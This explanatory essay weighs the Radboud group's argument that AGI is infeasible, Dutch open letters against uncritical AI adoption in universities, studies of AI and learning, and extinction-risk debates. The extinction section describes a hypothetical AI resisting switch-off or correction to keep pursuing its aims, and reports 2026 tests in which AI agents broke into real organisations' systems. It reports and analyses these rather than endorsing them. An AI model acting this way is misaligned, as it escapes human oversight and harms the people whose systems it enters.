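The Radboud group makes the strongest claim, that machine learning cannot produce AGI in any feasible amount of time, which would mean that AGI is not near, at least by that route. Biehl denies that generative AI is the universal tool its promoters describe. This is a reason to doubt that it will soon become AGI, but he does not argue that AGI is impossible. Altmeyer and colleagues argue only that certain evidence for AGI is unsound, and they treat AGI as a hypothesis that its supporters have yet to establish.

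The letter to von der Leyen disputes the evidence for a predicted date for human-level AI. Guest and van Rooij think such AI is infeasible, but a colleague who expected it in 2040 could also have signed. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many academics accept the impossibility argument.

The positions could also be wrong independently of each other. A flaw in the Ingenia Theorem would not make a linear probe better at detecting understanding. If a company built AGI by machine learning next year, the Radboud group would be wrong about feasibility, but the Delft group could still be right that a map inside Llama 2 was a poor reason to expect AGI.

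## The open letter against uncritical adoption of AI in Dutch universities

Several academics who signed the letter to von der Leyen had written to their own employers a few months earlier. In *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (27 June 2025), Guest, van Rooij and colleagues asked Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences to keep AI products out of their software and students' assignments.

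Thirty-one people signed the original text of this open letter, 15 of them from Radboud. They included Blokpoel and de Haan, as well as a microbiologist, an astronomer, a professor of literature and several specialists in education and law. By autumn 2026 the letter had 2,078 signatures, 1,919 of them verified. The signatories include students, a lawyer and a secondary-school teacher of Dutch, so not all of them are academics.

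### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wanted university boards to reconsider any direct financial relationship with AI companies. They also made five demands:

- Resist the introduction of AI into university software, "from Microsoft to OpenAI to Apple".
- Ban students from using AI for assignments, as universities already ban essay mills, which sell ready-made essays.
- Stop treating the technology industry's hype and false claims as normal.
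- Strengthen the freedom of staff to enforce these principles in their teaching and research, and on the computers they have to use for work.
- Support critical thinking about AI, keep the discussion free of conflicts of interest from industry funding, and always allow reasoned resistance.

The main reason for the ban on AI in assignments is that a degree is meant to certify a student's skills. A student writes an essay on the French Revolution to learn how to find sources, weigh them and build an argument, and may later use those skills on a problem nobody has solved. If a chatbot writes the essay, the signatories argue, the university certifies skills the student does not have. They state as an established fact that AI use hinders learning and "deskills" critical thought, meaning that people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work.

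The signatories also object that language models are built without regard for truth, so their output is at best true by accident. This is too strong for mathematics and other subjects in which companies train models to get checkable answers right. The claim is more convincing for quotations and references, because models can invent plausible ones.

The signatories also accuse AI companies of taking scholars' work without credit and of wanting universities' data to train their models. They add that AI products conflict with privacy, sustainability and democracy, and that introducing them without restriction violates the spirit of the EU AI Act.

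### No definition of AI

Egon Willighagen (2025), a researcher at Maastricht University, explains in *AI Technologies in Academia* why he hesitated to sign the letter. He kept getting stuck on its opening paragraph, which condemns AI without defining it and appeals to a law he had not read. After reading the law, he concluded that it does not apply to academia, so the signatories could appeal only to its spirit.

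That conclusion is too broad. The exemption he quotes covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It does not cover a commercial product that a university uses to mark exams, and the Act lists grading and admissions among its high-risk uses.

Willighagen disagreed with a literal ban on AI in assignments, since a teacher might have a good reason to use it. But he thought universities must ban it wherever an essay or report tests what a student has learned, because otherwise they are testing software. He also suspected the ban might distract from a more basic problem. Scholars at Radboud had doubted the value of written assignments long before ChatGPT, because they wanted to test scientific reasoning rather than the ability to write a narrative. If chatbots can write the narrative, teachers may need a different kind of test. He still urged his readers to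 sign the letter.

The missing definition also matters for students with disabilities. A counter-letter of 12 July 2025, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, asks universities to protect these students' access to technologies such as speech recognition, which often use neural networks. The signatories of the original letter probably did not want to take dictation software away from a student who cannot type, but a ban on "AI" could do so unless it included an exception.

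By November 2025 the counter-letter had one signature, from Rune Norderhaug, a researcher in Sausalito, California, so it is not evidence of a split among Dutch academics. It repeats the open letter's demands about academic freedom and critical thinking word for word. Some of its other arguments are weak. For example, it says that fear of AI is more common in English-speaking countries than in Asia, which has little to do with Dutch universities. Its objection to the open letter's claim about learning is more serious, and experiments can test it.

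### The position paper

Guest, Suarez and 16 co-authors made the case at greater length in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a position paper released on 5 September 2025. They compare AI with tobacco, combustion engines and social media, which people adopted uncritically or had imposed on them, and which scientists now regret having helped or failed to oppose. They complain that software updates now add chatbots to Microsoft Office without anyone asking staff or students. Andrea Reyes Elizondo, a co-author, presented the paper at Leiden University in February 2026. According to the seminar announcement, universities even expect academics to use AI in their teaching and research.

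The comparison with tobacco is partly about research funding. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest recalled that the tobacco industry had long used university research it subsidised to claim that its products were healthy. Van Rooij said that the AI industry now funds much of the academic research on AI, which could distort that research in a similar way. This argument does not depend on AI being as harmful as cigarettes, because a company with a stake in the results may influence which questions researchers ask even if its product is fairly good. However, the risk of distortion does not show that any particular study is wrong.

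The paper ends by comparing banning AI to banning smoking in public places. Cognitive Bleed's *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, a blog post by a teacher of academic writing, objects that universities can ban cigarettes from classrooms but not AI, because AI is already part of Word and Google. Guest and colleagues also complain about this bundling, but they think universities should resist it. As large customers, universities can at least ask a supplier to switch a feature off.

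A more important difference is that smoking bans largely protect other people from smoke, while a student who relies on a chatbot mainly harms their own education. Students who write their own essays may also suffer if they are graded against chatbot-written ones, but that is a reason to ban AI only in graded work. Smoking also harms the lungs however a person does it, whereas a chatbot's effect on learning may depend on how a student uses it.

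### Why the group rejects the term "generative AI"

Guest and colleagues say that phrases like "generative AI" impede scholarly discussion because their purpose is to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. "AI" can mean a field of study, a method or a product. A university that says it "uses AI" might mean that its biologists count cells in microscope images with a program they wrote, or that it sends student essays to an American company. Someone who hears that AI has improved medical imaging may then think better of an unrelated chatbot.

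Adding "generative" to "AI" does not clarify much. In statistics, a generative model describes how data like the observed data could arise, and it can be very simple. A table of how often each English word follows another can generate text, though not very good text. The label therefore does not identify what is new about ChatGPT, who owns it, or what it does with people's data.

Guest and van Rooij go further in *Mind erosion*, an opinion piece in DT Next. They write that "artificial intelligence", a term from 1955, has always been more of a marketing phrase than a classification. This seems to conflict with their open letter, in which they say that the term scientifically refers to a field of study and that industry misuses it. Both claims could be partly true, since the people who named the field were also asking for money. *70 years of AI hype* (2025), a blog post that collects quotations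 from the position paper, includes their 1955 proposal, in which they thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. It also quotes the critic Tom Athanasiou, who wrote in 1985 that the culture of AI thrives on exaggeration and refuses to examine its own failures.

These quotations show that the hype is old, but not that today's claims are false, because a prediction can fail for 70 years and then come true. Guest and colleagues are more convincing when they reject the idea that this time is so different that universities have nothing to learn from earlier disappointments.

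Guest and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 and published it in the journal *Digital Culture and Education*. The new abstract mentions petroleum instead of combustion engines and no longer refers to social media, Microsoft Office or the open letter. They now criticize terms like "generative AI" near the beginning and list ideas they want universities to reject, including the beliefs that everyone must embrace the future, that the current hype cycle is unique, and that all students now cheat or need AI. The 2025 version had already discussed most of these ideas, so the change is mainly in emphasis. They still ask universities to counter the industry's marketing and to protect critical thinking, academic freedom and scientific integrity.

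### Academic values and careful use

Guest and colleagues organise much of their case around the five principles of the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity:

- **Honesty:** researchers disclose any use of AI and do not make unfounded claims about what it can do.
- **Scrupulousness:** they use only products that someone has specified and validated for the scientific task in question.
- **Transparency:** the technology is open source, and others can reproduce its results.
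- **Independence:** companies' agendas do not bias the research, and researchers declare conflicts of interest.
- **Responsibility:** the product does not harm people, animals or the environment, or break laws on matters such as copyright, privacy and labour.

A biologist who wants to count cells automatically could meet these conditions by comparing the program's counts with manual counts and publishing the code. ChatGPT does not meet the condition of transparency because OpenAI keeps the details of its models secret. The company can also change or withdraw a model, so a researcher who repeats an analysis next year may get a different answer and be unable to find out why.

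In *Against the “Against”* (2025), a reply written with ChatGPT, a Replication Index blogger complains that the paper treats all AI use as uncritical. That is not quite fair, since these principles allow a validated, open tool. But they exclude nearly every AI product that students and most academics use, however carefully they use it. The transparency principle might also exclude much other commercial software, although other researchers can usually check a statistics package by applying the same published formula in a different program.

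The blogger gives four examples of useful AI. Psychologists can ask it about statistical methods they find difficult, students can practise arguing with it, beginners can get help with texts written for specialists, and non-native English speakers can polish their writing. The last example is the strongest, because reviewers of a statistics paper are not supposed to grade its English. The others depend on whether students still do the thinking and whether the explanations are accurate. If an AI summary of a difficult text is wrong, a student who needed the summary will struggle to notice.

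Downes (2025), a Canadian specialist in online learning, dismissed the paper's premise, writing that he could not think of anything academics had adopted uncritically and that AI was the most criticised technology he had seen in his career. This fairly describes what academics write, but Guest and colleagues are complaining about what universities buy and what software companies add without asking. Downes also thought that Guest and colleagues should defend values such as openness and diversity directly instead of attacking AI. But a university board could not use a general defence of openness to decide whether to switch on a chatbot in its office software.

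### Which arguments depend on AGI being infeasible

The open letter does not mention AGI in its main text, although its reading list includes the article with the Ingenia Theorem. Most of its arguments would still hold if the theorem turned out not to apply to people. A company can take books without permission, fund favourable research or add a chatbot to Word without asking, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. If AGI arrived soon, universities would have even more reason to worry about depending on a few companies, because those companies would control much more of the work.

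Other arguments depend on what AI cannot do. The signatories call the models useless to universities and say the technologies lack the capacities companies advertise. These are claims about the products of 2025, and someone could test them without a theorem about AGI, but they can also go out of date. A university that banned a product only because it was unreliable would have to reconsider the ban whenever a better version came out.

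The theorem would make this kind of objection permanent. If AI systems are only decoys and can never come close to human thought, a university need not keep checking whether the latest one can do a scholar's work. Guest and van Rooij are more cautious in their opinion piece, where they say that AI models demonstrably lack certain cognitive abilities and "may never" develop them. Their claim that industry exaggerates how much intellectual work it can automate does not require a proof of impossibility.

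The deskilling argument does not depend on AI being unreliable. Guest told Radboud University that students who learn through automation won't be able to solve problems when something breaks, which she expected to happen often. If AI becomes more reliable, things will break less often, but the people in charge will also get less practice at fixing them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which is on the letter's reading list. Operators have to take over when an automated plant fails, but they lose the skills to do so because it normally runs without them. The argument would lose much of its force only if AI could also handle the failures, and even then a university might want graduates who can think for themselves.

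The group uses "inevitable" in two ways that are easy to confuse. The Ingenia Theorem is about whether engineers are bound to succeed in building AGI, while the position paper is about whether universities are bound to adopt existing products. The theorem does not help answer the second question, because a university board can cancel a contract for a very capable system or sign one for a useless system.

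### Whether AI makes students learn less

The counter-letter's main objection is that the signatories have misunderstood how people use outside help to think. People can hold only a little information in mind at once, so they make notes or write down the intermediate steps of a calculation, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. The counter-letter attributes the objection to the researcher Cat Hicks and adds that people should not rely on such help too much.

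Offloading may help or harm learning depending on what a student offloads. Writing down a subtotal lets a student concentrate on the next step of the problem, while asking a chatbot for the solution leaves no next step to practise. The signatories' reading list includes a 2025 survey by Michael Gerlich, in which people who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. Researchers cannot determine from a survey whether AI weakened people's thinking or whether people who think less critically use AI more, but they can test this with an experiment that randomly assigns who uses AI.

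*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without AI or notes. One group of classes practised with only their books and notes, and a second used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. A third used a version that gave hints instead of answers and had teachers' solutions and common mistakes in its instructions.

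Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the group without AI during practice, but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher during practice and about the same in the exam. The ordinary chatbot therefore harmed learning, as the signatories claim. The hint-giving version, which was designed for teaching, neither harmed nor improved it, although the practice scores might have led a teacher to think it helped a great deal.

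Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, studied 194 students on a Harvard physics course. Over two weeks, each student learned one topic in a class with group exercises and another at home with an AI tutor, and two groups did these in opposite orders. The instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and told it not to reveal too much at once. The median test gain was more than twice as large after AI tutoring, and students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class.

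The estimated effect was between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for teaching. If scores follow a bell curve, even the lower figure means that a typical student with the AI tutor would do better than about 77% of students taught in class. However, the students took the tests right after the lessons, so the experiment does not show how much they remembered later. It also compared the tutor with a class, not with the same exercises on paper at home, so some of the benefit may have come from working at one's own pace.

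Even programmers, who already know how to learn, can have the same problem as the Turkish pupils. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

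Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better than those who let it write the code. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have done better because they were more interested in learning. Anthropic, which did the research, sells AI programming tools and had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

In interviews with the Dutch magazine EW in January 2026, Dutch education specialists suggested why the way students use AI might matter so much. Steven Raaijmakers, who trains teachers at Utrecht University, said he already sees students who can hardly learn without AI. His colleague Laura Koenders said someone with a solid knowledge of a subject can judge whether an AI's answer is right, while a beginner has nothing to compare it with. The magazine calls this theory unconfirmed. Raaijmakers also said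 a good use for a chatbot is to quiz students aloud while they walk. Quizzing helps people learn, but until recently it often required another person.

Felienne Hermans, who signed the letter and co-wrote the position paper, told the magazine that students' language skills had been declining for years and that AI makes the decline worse. The long decline makes it harder to tell how much AI contributes to it. She also worried that if everyone tries out ideas on a machine that recycles old ones, nobody will come up with anything new.

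The letter's statement that AI has been shown to hinder learning is therefore true for some uses but not as a general rule. The experiments support banning chatbots that just give students the answers while they practise, but not banning every kind of AI tutor. They are weaker evidence on essays, which the signatories care most about, because none tested writing or critical thinking, or lasted long enough to show the effects over a whole degree. The experiments in Turkey and at Harvard also used models from 2023. Better models make fewer mistakes, which would help students who want an explanation but also make it safer to copy the answer.

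### How universities responded

The organisers emailed the letter to Radboud's executive board, which could have met its demands, on 8 July 2025. On 7 July 2026, Guest wrote beneath the letter that the board had not replied. Other parts of the university engaged with the group's concerns. Radboud's communications staff publicised the position paper with a headline saying that opposition to AI's inevitability was possible and necessary. In 2024, the Faculty of Arts had adopted guidance on generative AI and research integrity by Mark Dingemanse, who later signed the letter.

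In 2024, Willighagen was pleasantly surprised by the depth of a discussion at Maastricht about when to use AI, in which the default was not to use it. A year later, he also found his university promoting AI uncritically.

Universities cannot assume that students share the signatories' views. Guest told Radboud University that large numbers of students would favour a ban on ChatGPT and similar tools, and that "study after study" shows that students want to develop critical thinking. But a University of Groningen council member was surprised by how many students wanted AI to replace skills such as writing essays and summarising texts, according to *A reflection on Generative AI and University* (2026). The post is by the Science Faction, a group on the university council, and is not official policy.

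The post recommends small, carefully monitored experiments that the university can stop if they fail, rather than adopting AI everywhere or ignoring it. It compares forcing students to use AI despite their ethical objections to making vegetarians eat steak in class. It also warns that a university that has designed its courses around AI could face a much larger bill if companies stop subsidising heavy users. According to one estimate it cites, a user with a $200 subscription had consumed about $2,180 worth of AI at the rates companies charge per unit of text.

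Utrecht University went further in adopting the technology. It has its own chatbot, UU AI-Chat, along with staff training and an ethical code of conduct for AI. In autumn 2026, a spokesperson mentioned these to DUB, the university's independent news site, while explaining that communications staff sometimes use AI when working on texts for the university's leaders. The spokesperson said AI helps with ideas, shortening and translation, and that people always contribute something of their own.

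The question had come up because of an investigation at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Erasmus Magazine put five speeches and 87 LinkedIn posts by members of the executive board through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. As Welingelichte Kringen's *Speech van Erasmus-collegevoorzitter volgens detector 100% door AI geschreven* summarises the findings, Pangram attributed more than half the text of three speeches to a chatbot:

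- 60% of a speech by the board's president, Annelien Bredenoord, at the opening of the academic year;
- all of another speech by Bredenoord, for a visit by the president of Estonia;
- all of a speech by the rector, Jantine Schuit, at the start of a series of dialogues on academic freedom.

The program also found AI in about half of the two leaders' LinkedIn posts. Detectors can make mistakes, so these percentages are estimates. But a university spokesperson confirmed that the communications department regularly uses AI for speeches and posts, and disputed only that AI produces complete texts. Schuit told Erasmus Magazine that this saves a lot of time, and that she always reads the texts first and sometimes changes them.

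Leaders used speechwriters long before chatbots existed, and their speeches don't count toward a degree. A university can therefore let its communications department use AI while forbidding students to use it for essays that test their skills, without contradicting itself. The position paper's principle of honesty is harder to satisfy, since it would require leaders to tell their audiences that they used AI. Using AI to write a speech is also a strange way to open a discussion of academic freedom, which is supposed to protect what academics themselves want to say.

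Reading a text beforehand does not always catch its mistakes. In her speech to open the academic year in 2025, Petra De Sutter, the rector of Ghent University in Belgium, quoted three statements that a chatbot had made up, including one attributed to Einstein. In January 2026 she gave up an honorary doctorate from the University of Amsterdam. Suzan Verberne, a professor who studies how computers process language, criticized AI-written speeches more generally, calling them polished hot air in Erasmus Magazine.

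### The petitions on digital autonomy

A separate campaign in 2025 was about universities' dependence on large technology companies for all kinds of software. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, Bart Jacobs and Tamar Sharon at Radboud started a petition, and Meijer and van Dijck adapted it for Utrecht in *Open letter to the Executive University Board* (2025). They asked colleagues to sign by 16 April, more than two months before the letter on AI, which Hoepman later signed.

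Utrecht University relied on Microsoft for email, documents, video calls and data storage. Meijer and van Dijck warned that the US government could cut off the connections that let people log in, which would stop all teaching and research at once. American law can also require Microsoft to hand over data, even if the servers are in Europe. Meijer and van Dijck added that universities that buy everything from outside lose the staff and knowledge needed to run their own systems, which leaves them with even less choice.

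The rectors of the Dutch universities had expressed similar concerns in 2019, but almost all the universities had since moved to the companies' cloud services. Meijer and van Dijck accepted that Utrecht could not switch back immediately. They asked it to aim to stop being a mere consumer of these services within three years, starting by running its own mail server and trying Nextcloud, an open-source system for storing and sharing files. They also wanted it to work with other European universities and with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions. Margot van der Starre replied for Utrecht's executive board on 9 July 2025.

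AI appears in the petition mainly as an example, because Microsoft had added its Copilot assistant to Office and so affected how people teach and do research. The two campaigns therefore overlap, but a university could satisfy one without satisfying the other. A university that ran an open-source chatbot on its own servers would no longer send data to an American company, but students could still use the chatbot to write essays. Banning AI would make students write their own essays, but if the university kept its email with Microsoft, the US government could still lock them out of their accounts.

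## What the critiques imply for arguments about human extinction

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. The main text of the 2024 article on the Ingenia Theorem does not discuss this possibility. But if machine learning cannot feasibly produce AGI, as the article claims, the first step of the best-known argument for extinction risk fails.

### The premises of the argument

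Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Many people who worry about extinction claim only that this might happen. Their version has four premises:

1. People can build AI that outperforms humans at a broad range of tasks.
2. They may build it soon.
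3. It may pursue aims that conflict with ours.
4. People may fail to stop it.

The conclusion is that AI may cause human extinction, perhaps within decades.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain why an AI's aims might conflict with ours. It is hard to say exactly what we want, as King Midas found when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. AIs with very different aims can also share intermediate goals. An AI that runs a factory cannot maximise output if somebody switches it off or cuts its electricity, so it has a reason to prevent both, whatever the factory makes. It would therefore resist correction, and if it were much better than people at planning and persuasion, it might succeed.

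The Ingenia Theorem bears on whether people can build such an AI and how soon. If it applied to human behaviour, it would support what Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. They discuss three other ways humanity could survive: humanity bans the research, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The theorem would make these more likely only in that a long delay would give people more time to work on them.

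The group's conclusion might even imply that an AI's aims are more likely to conflict with ours. One way to give an AI acceptable aims is to train it on examples of what people approve of. This is a case of AI-by-Learning, in which the situation is a proposed action and the behaviour is answering "yes" or "no". The group thinks that even single capacities such as language are too open-ended to learn from examples, and it would be odd to think that moral judgement is easier. Someone who accepts this conclusion should therefore expect engineers to struggle to teach human values to a powerful AI, even if they managed to build one in some other way.

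### A dangerous system need not be human-like

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has made one of the most careful versions of the extinction argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes his first premise, which is about systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. He does not require these systems to think or behave as people do.

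The Ingenia Theorem, by contrast, is about matching human behaviour. In the earlier example, eight of the 512 possible behaviours were human-like. Suppose a program always finds a ninth behaviour that works better than anything a person would do. Its accuracy is zero because that behaviour is not human-like, so it fails Dr. Ingenia's test. A proof that building a program to pass this test is infeasible therefore does not rule out building one that outperforms people.

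The group's best answer is that taking over the world is not a narrow task. An AI that tried it would have to deal with soldiers, voters, power cuts and rumours, often in situations unlike anything in its training. Handling these situations requires the open-endedness that the group thinks machine learning cannot produce. If AI systems also go wrong in exponentially many situations, as the group predicts, people would have plenty of chances to notice and stop such an AI.

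This is a good reason to doubt that a brilliant but narrow system could defeat humanity by itself. But the group would have to show that the errors are failures at the task, because the theorem is about departures from human behaviour, and some of those may be improvements.

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without having any aims. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the danger of AI with conflicting aims from the dangers of accidents and misuse. They cite a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues in which a drug-design system, which was far from AGI, generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones. A chemical weapon could not plausibly kill everyone. An engineered pathogen might not either, but the Ingenia Theorem does not help determine whether one could.

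AI systems can also do harm without having human-like minds. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. An agent needs technical skill and persistence to get into a company's computers, but it can do so without understanding why a chess opponent has stormed out of the room. The agents could therefore have been decoys in the group's sense and still done the same damage.

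These incidents do not establish that AI could cause extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten and someone who thinks it is negligible could both have expected agents that are good at hacking to sometimes hack the wrong target, so the break-ins give neither much reason to change their mind. An AI that had entered a company's network would still need to find a way to kill billions of people, including many who live far from any computer, and keep others from shutting it down in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats extinction separately from technological accidents.

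Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a superintelligent AI would face many physical limits before it could go rogue in this way. It adds that researchers would have several opportunities to reduce the danger by working on more tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority. The 2026 incidents slightly weaken the second point, because safety tests are supposed to be one of those opportunities and the harm happened during them. Still, people discovered the break-ins and responded, which they might not manage with a far more capable system.

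### Training by trial and error

Dr. Ingenia's examples record what people do. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and some of its moves surprised experts.

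Van Rooij and colleagues say that their theorem covers such training too, because Dr. Ingenia is free to use "any means or methods". She could use reinforcement learning, but she would still have to end up with a program that matches samples of human behaviour. The theorem covers every method for reaching that particular target, but it does not show that other targets are hard to reach.

A better reply for the group would be that an AI with the full breadth of human cognition could presumably imitate a person if asked, at least slightly better than chance. Anyone who could feasibly build AGI by trial and error could then feasibly meet Dr. Ingenia's very low standard. So if meeting that standard is infeasible, building AGI by trial and error is too.

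This reply is valid for AGI as the group defines it, but it depends on the theorem applying to people in particular. As Guerzhoy objects, nobody has shown that it does. The reply also does not cover systems that are dangerous but bad at imitating people.

The group could instead try to prove a new theorem about learning from scores. Such a theorem would not be surprising, because finding the best sequence of actions is known to be intractable for many general classes of problem. But it would leave open, as the Ingenia Theorem does, whether the tasks that matter are among the hard cases. Go on boards of any size is also intractable in general, yet AlphaGo Zero did not need to play perfectly to beat every human.

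### "Not inevitable" and "will not happen"

AGI could have a 90% probability without being inevitable. The extinction argument requires only a probability high enough to worry about, just as people insure their houses against fire without believing that a fire is inevitable.

The group could best answer by pointing to its much stronger claims. It calls human-like AI astronomically unlikely in the next few decades, and Guest says in a press release reposted by ScienceBlog that we would "run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close" to creating AGI by machine learning. If these forecasts are right, extinction caused by AGI from machine learning would be about as unlikely as AGI itself. But neither forecast follows from the theorem.

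A reader who is unsure whether the group is right can still work out how much its argument should matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI this century, and a 10% chance that AGI, if it arrives, causes a catastrophe in which nearly everybody dies. The total risk is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05,$$

or 5%. These numbers are only illustrative. The 10% has to allow for everything that could still go right, including possibilities nobody has thought of.

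Now this person reads the 2024 article and comes to think there is a 20% chance that AGI is infeasible. If the original 50% did not already allow for that possibility, it falls to $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, or 40%, and the total risk falls from 5% to 4%. More generally, a probability $c$ that AGI is infeasible leaves a risk of $(1-c) \times 5\%$.

| Credence that AGI is infeasible | Remaining risk |
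|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 98% | 0.1% |
| 99.998% | 0.0001% |

The required credence depends on how small a risk one is willing to ignore. Someone who ignores risks below 1% needs to be more than 80% sure that AGI is infeasible, while someone who ignores only risks below one in a million needs to be more than 99.998% sure. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to critics who want less talk of extinction, argues that a risk needs less evidence to deserve attention the worse its possible outcome is. On that view, even 98% might not be enough, because it would leave a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to eight million expected deaths. Not everyone thinks that decisions should follow expected deaths when probabilities are this uncertain, but few people would ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance that a new power station kills everybody in the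 country.

Mathematical proof might seem to justify a credence of 98% or more. However, a reader can be nearly certain of the theorem and still doubt what the group infers from it. Suppose that someone is 99% sure that the proof is correct and thinks that, if so, there is a 50% chance that it carries over to human behaviour. If it does, they think there is another 50% chance that every dangerous AI would have to be human-like in the theorem's sense. The probability that the theorem rules out the danger is then

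$$0.99 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.25,$$

which reduces the risk from 5% to about 3.8%. Making the proof itself completely certain would hardly change this result. The group would have to make a better case for the two steps after it.

Expert opinion does not settle whether AGI is feasible. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That figure is the share of researchers who held this view, not the probability that AGI is infeasible. The question also covered only current approaches, and a different one might work.

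A reader can also dismiss extinction risk without the theorem. Someone who thinks AGI would have only a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe starts with a total risk of 0.05% instead of 5%. They disagree with the extinction argument mainly about what goals an AI would have and whether people could control it. Proving AGI infeasible would lower their estimate further, but it would not be the main reason they are unworried.

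### Whether talk of extinction is hype

The Radboud group also criticizes hype. On 14 January 2023, about six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, van Rooij published a blog post titled *Stop feeding the hype and start resisting*. Van Rooij and colleagues cite it in their 2024 article, which lists a label that helps to sell technologies and gain funding as one meaning of "AI". This criticism, like the demand about hype in *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, concerns exaggerated claims about AI in general. Other critics have made the same case against warnings of extinction.

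The AI Now Institute says that warnings about AI causing human extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful. It says they also encourage an arms race in which the United States must keep the technology from China, and so strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. The institute points out that OpenAI said in its 2015 founding announcement that human-level AI could do society enormous good or enormous damage. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of automated decisions, says that people should not treat AGI as inevitable.

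If existing AI systems are only decoys, warnings that their successors may kill everyone are free advertising for AI companies. But this argument assumes that the successors will not be dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Vaccine makers profit from warnings of an epidemic, but the epidemic may still be coming, and finding out requires looking at the evidence about the disease.

Some critics add that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as misinformation, biased decisions and the loss of privacy. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who had put large sums into AI companies.

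Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument and find its causal claims unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, as warnings of extinction became more common. They think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. They also note that many academics and members of civil society signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk without sharing the commercial interests of the technology executives who signed it. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so he is not neutral. But the critics still need evidence that the warnings caused what they complain about, and a simultaneous rise in investment is not enough.

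### An experimental test of distraction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States, Study 2 had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Study 3 had 4,800 in the United States.

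One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate risks, and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

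The headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If such headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks, shown in the table, should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
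| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted their P-values, because with that many tests, three or four P-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the effects were real.

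Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of those is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh, the impact rating in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points and only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A fall would be expected if the distraction argument were right, but the larger Study 3 did not replicate it, so it may have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

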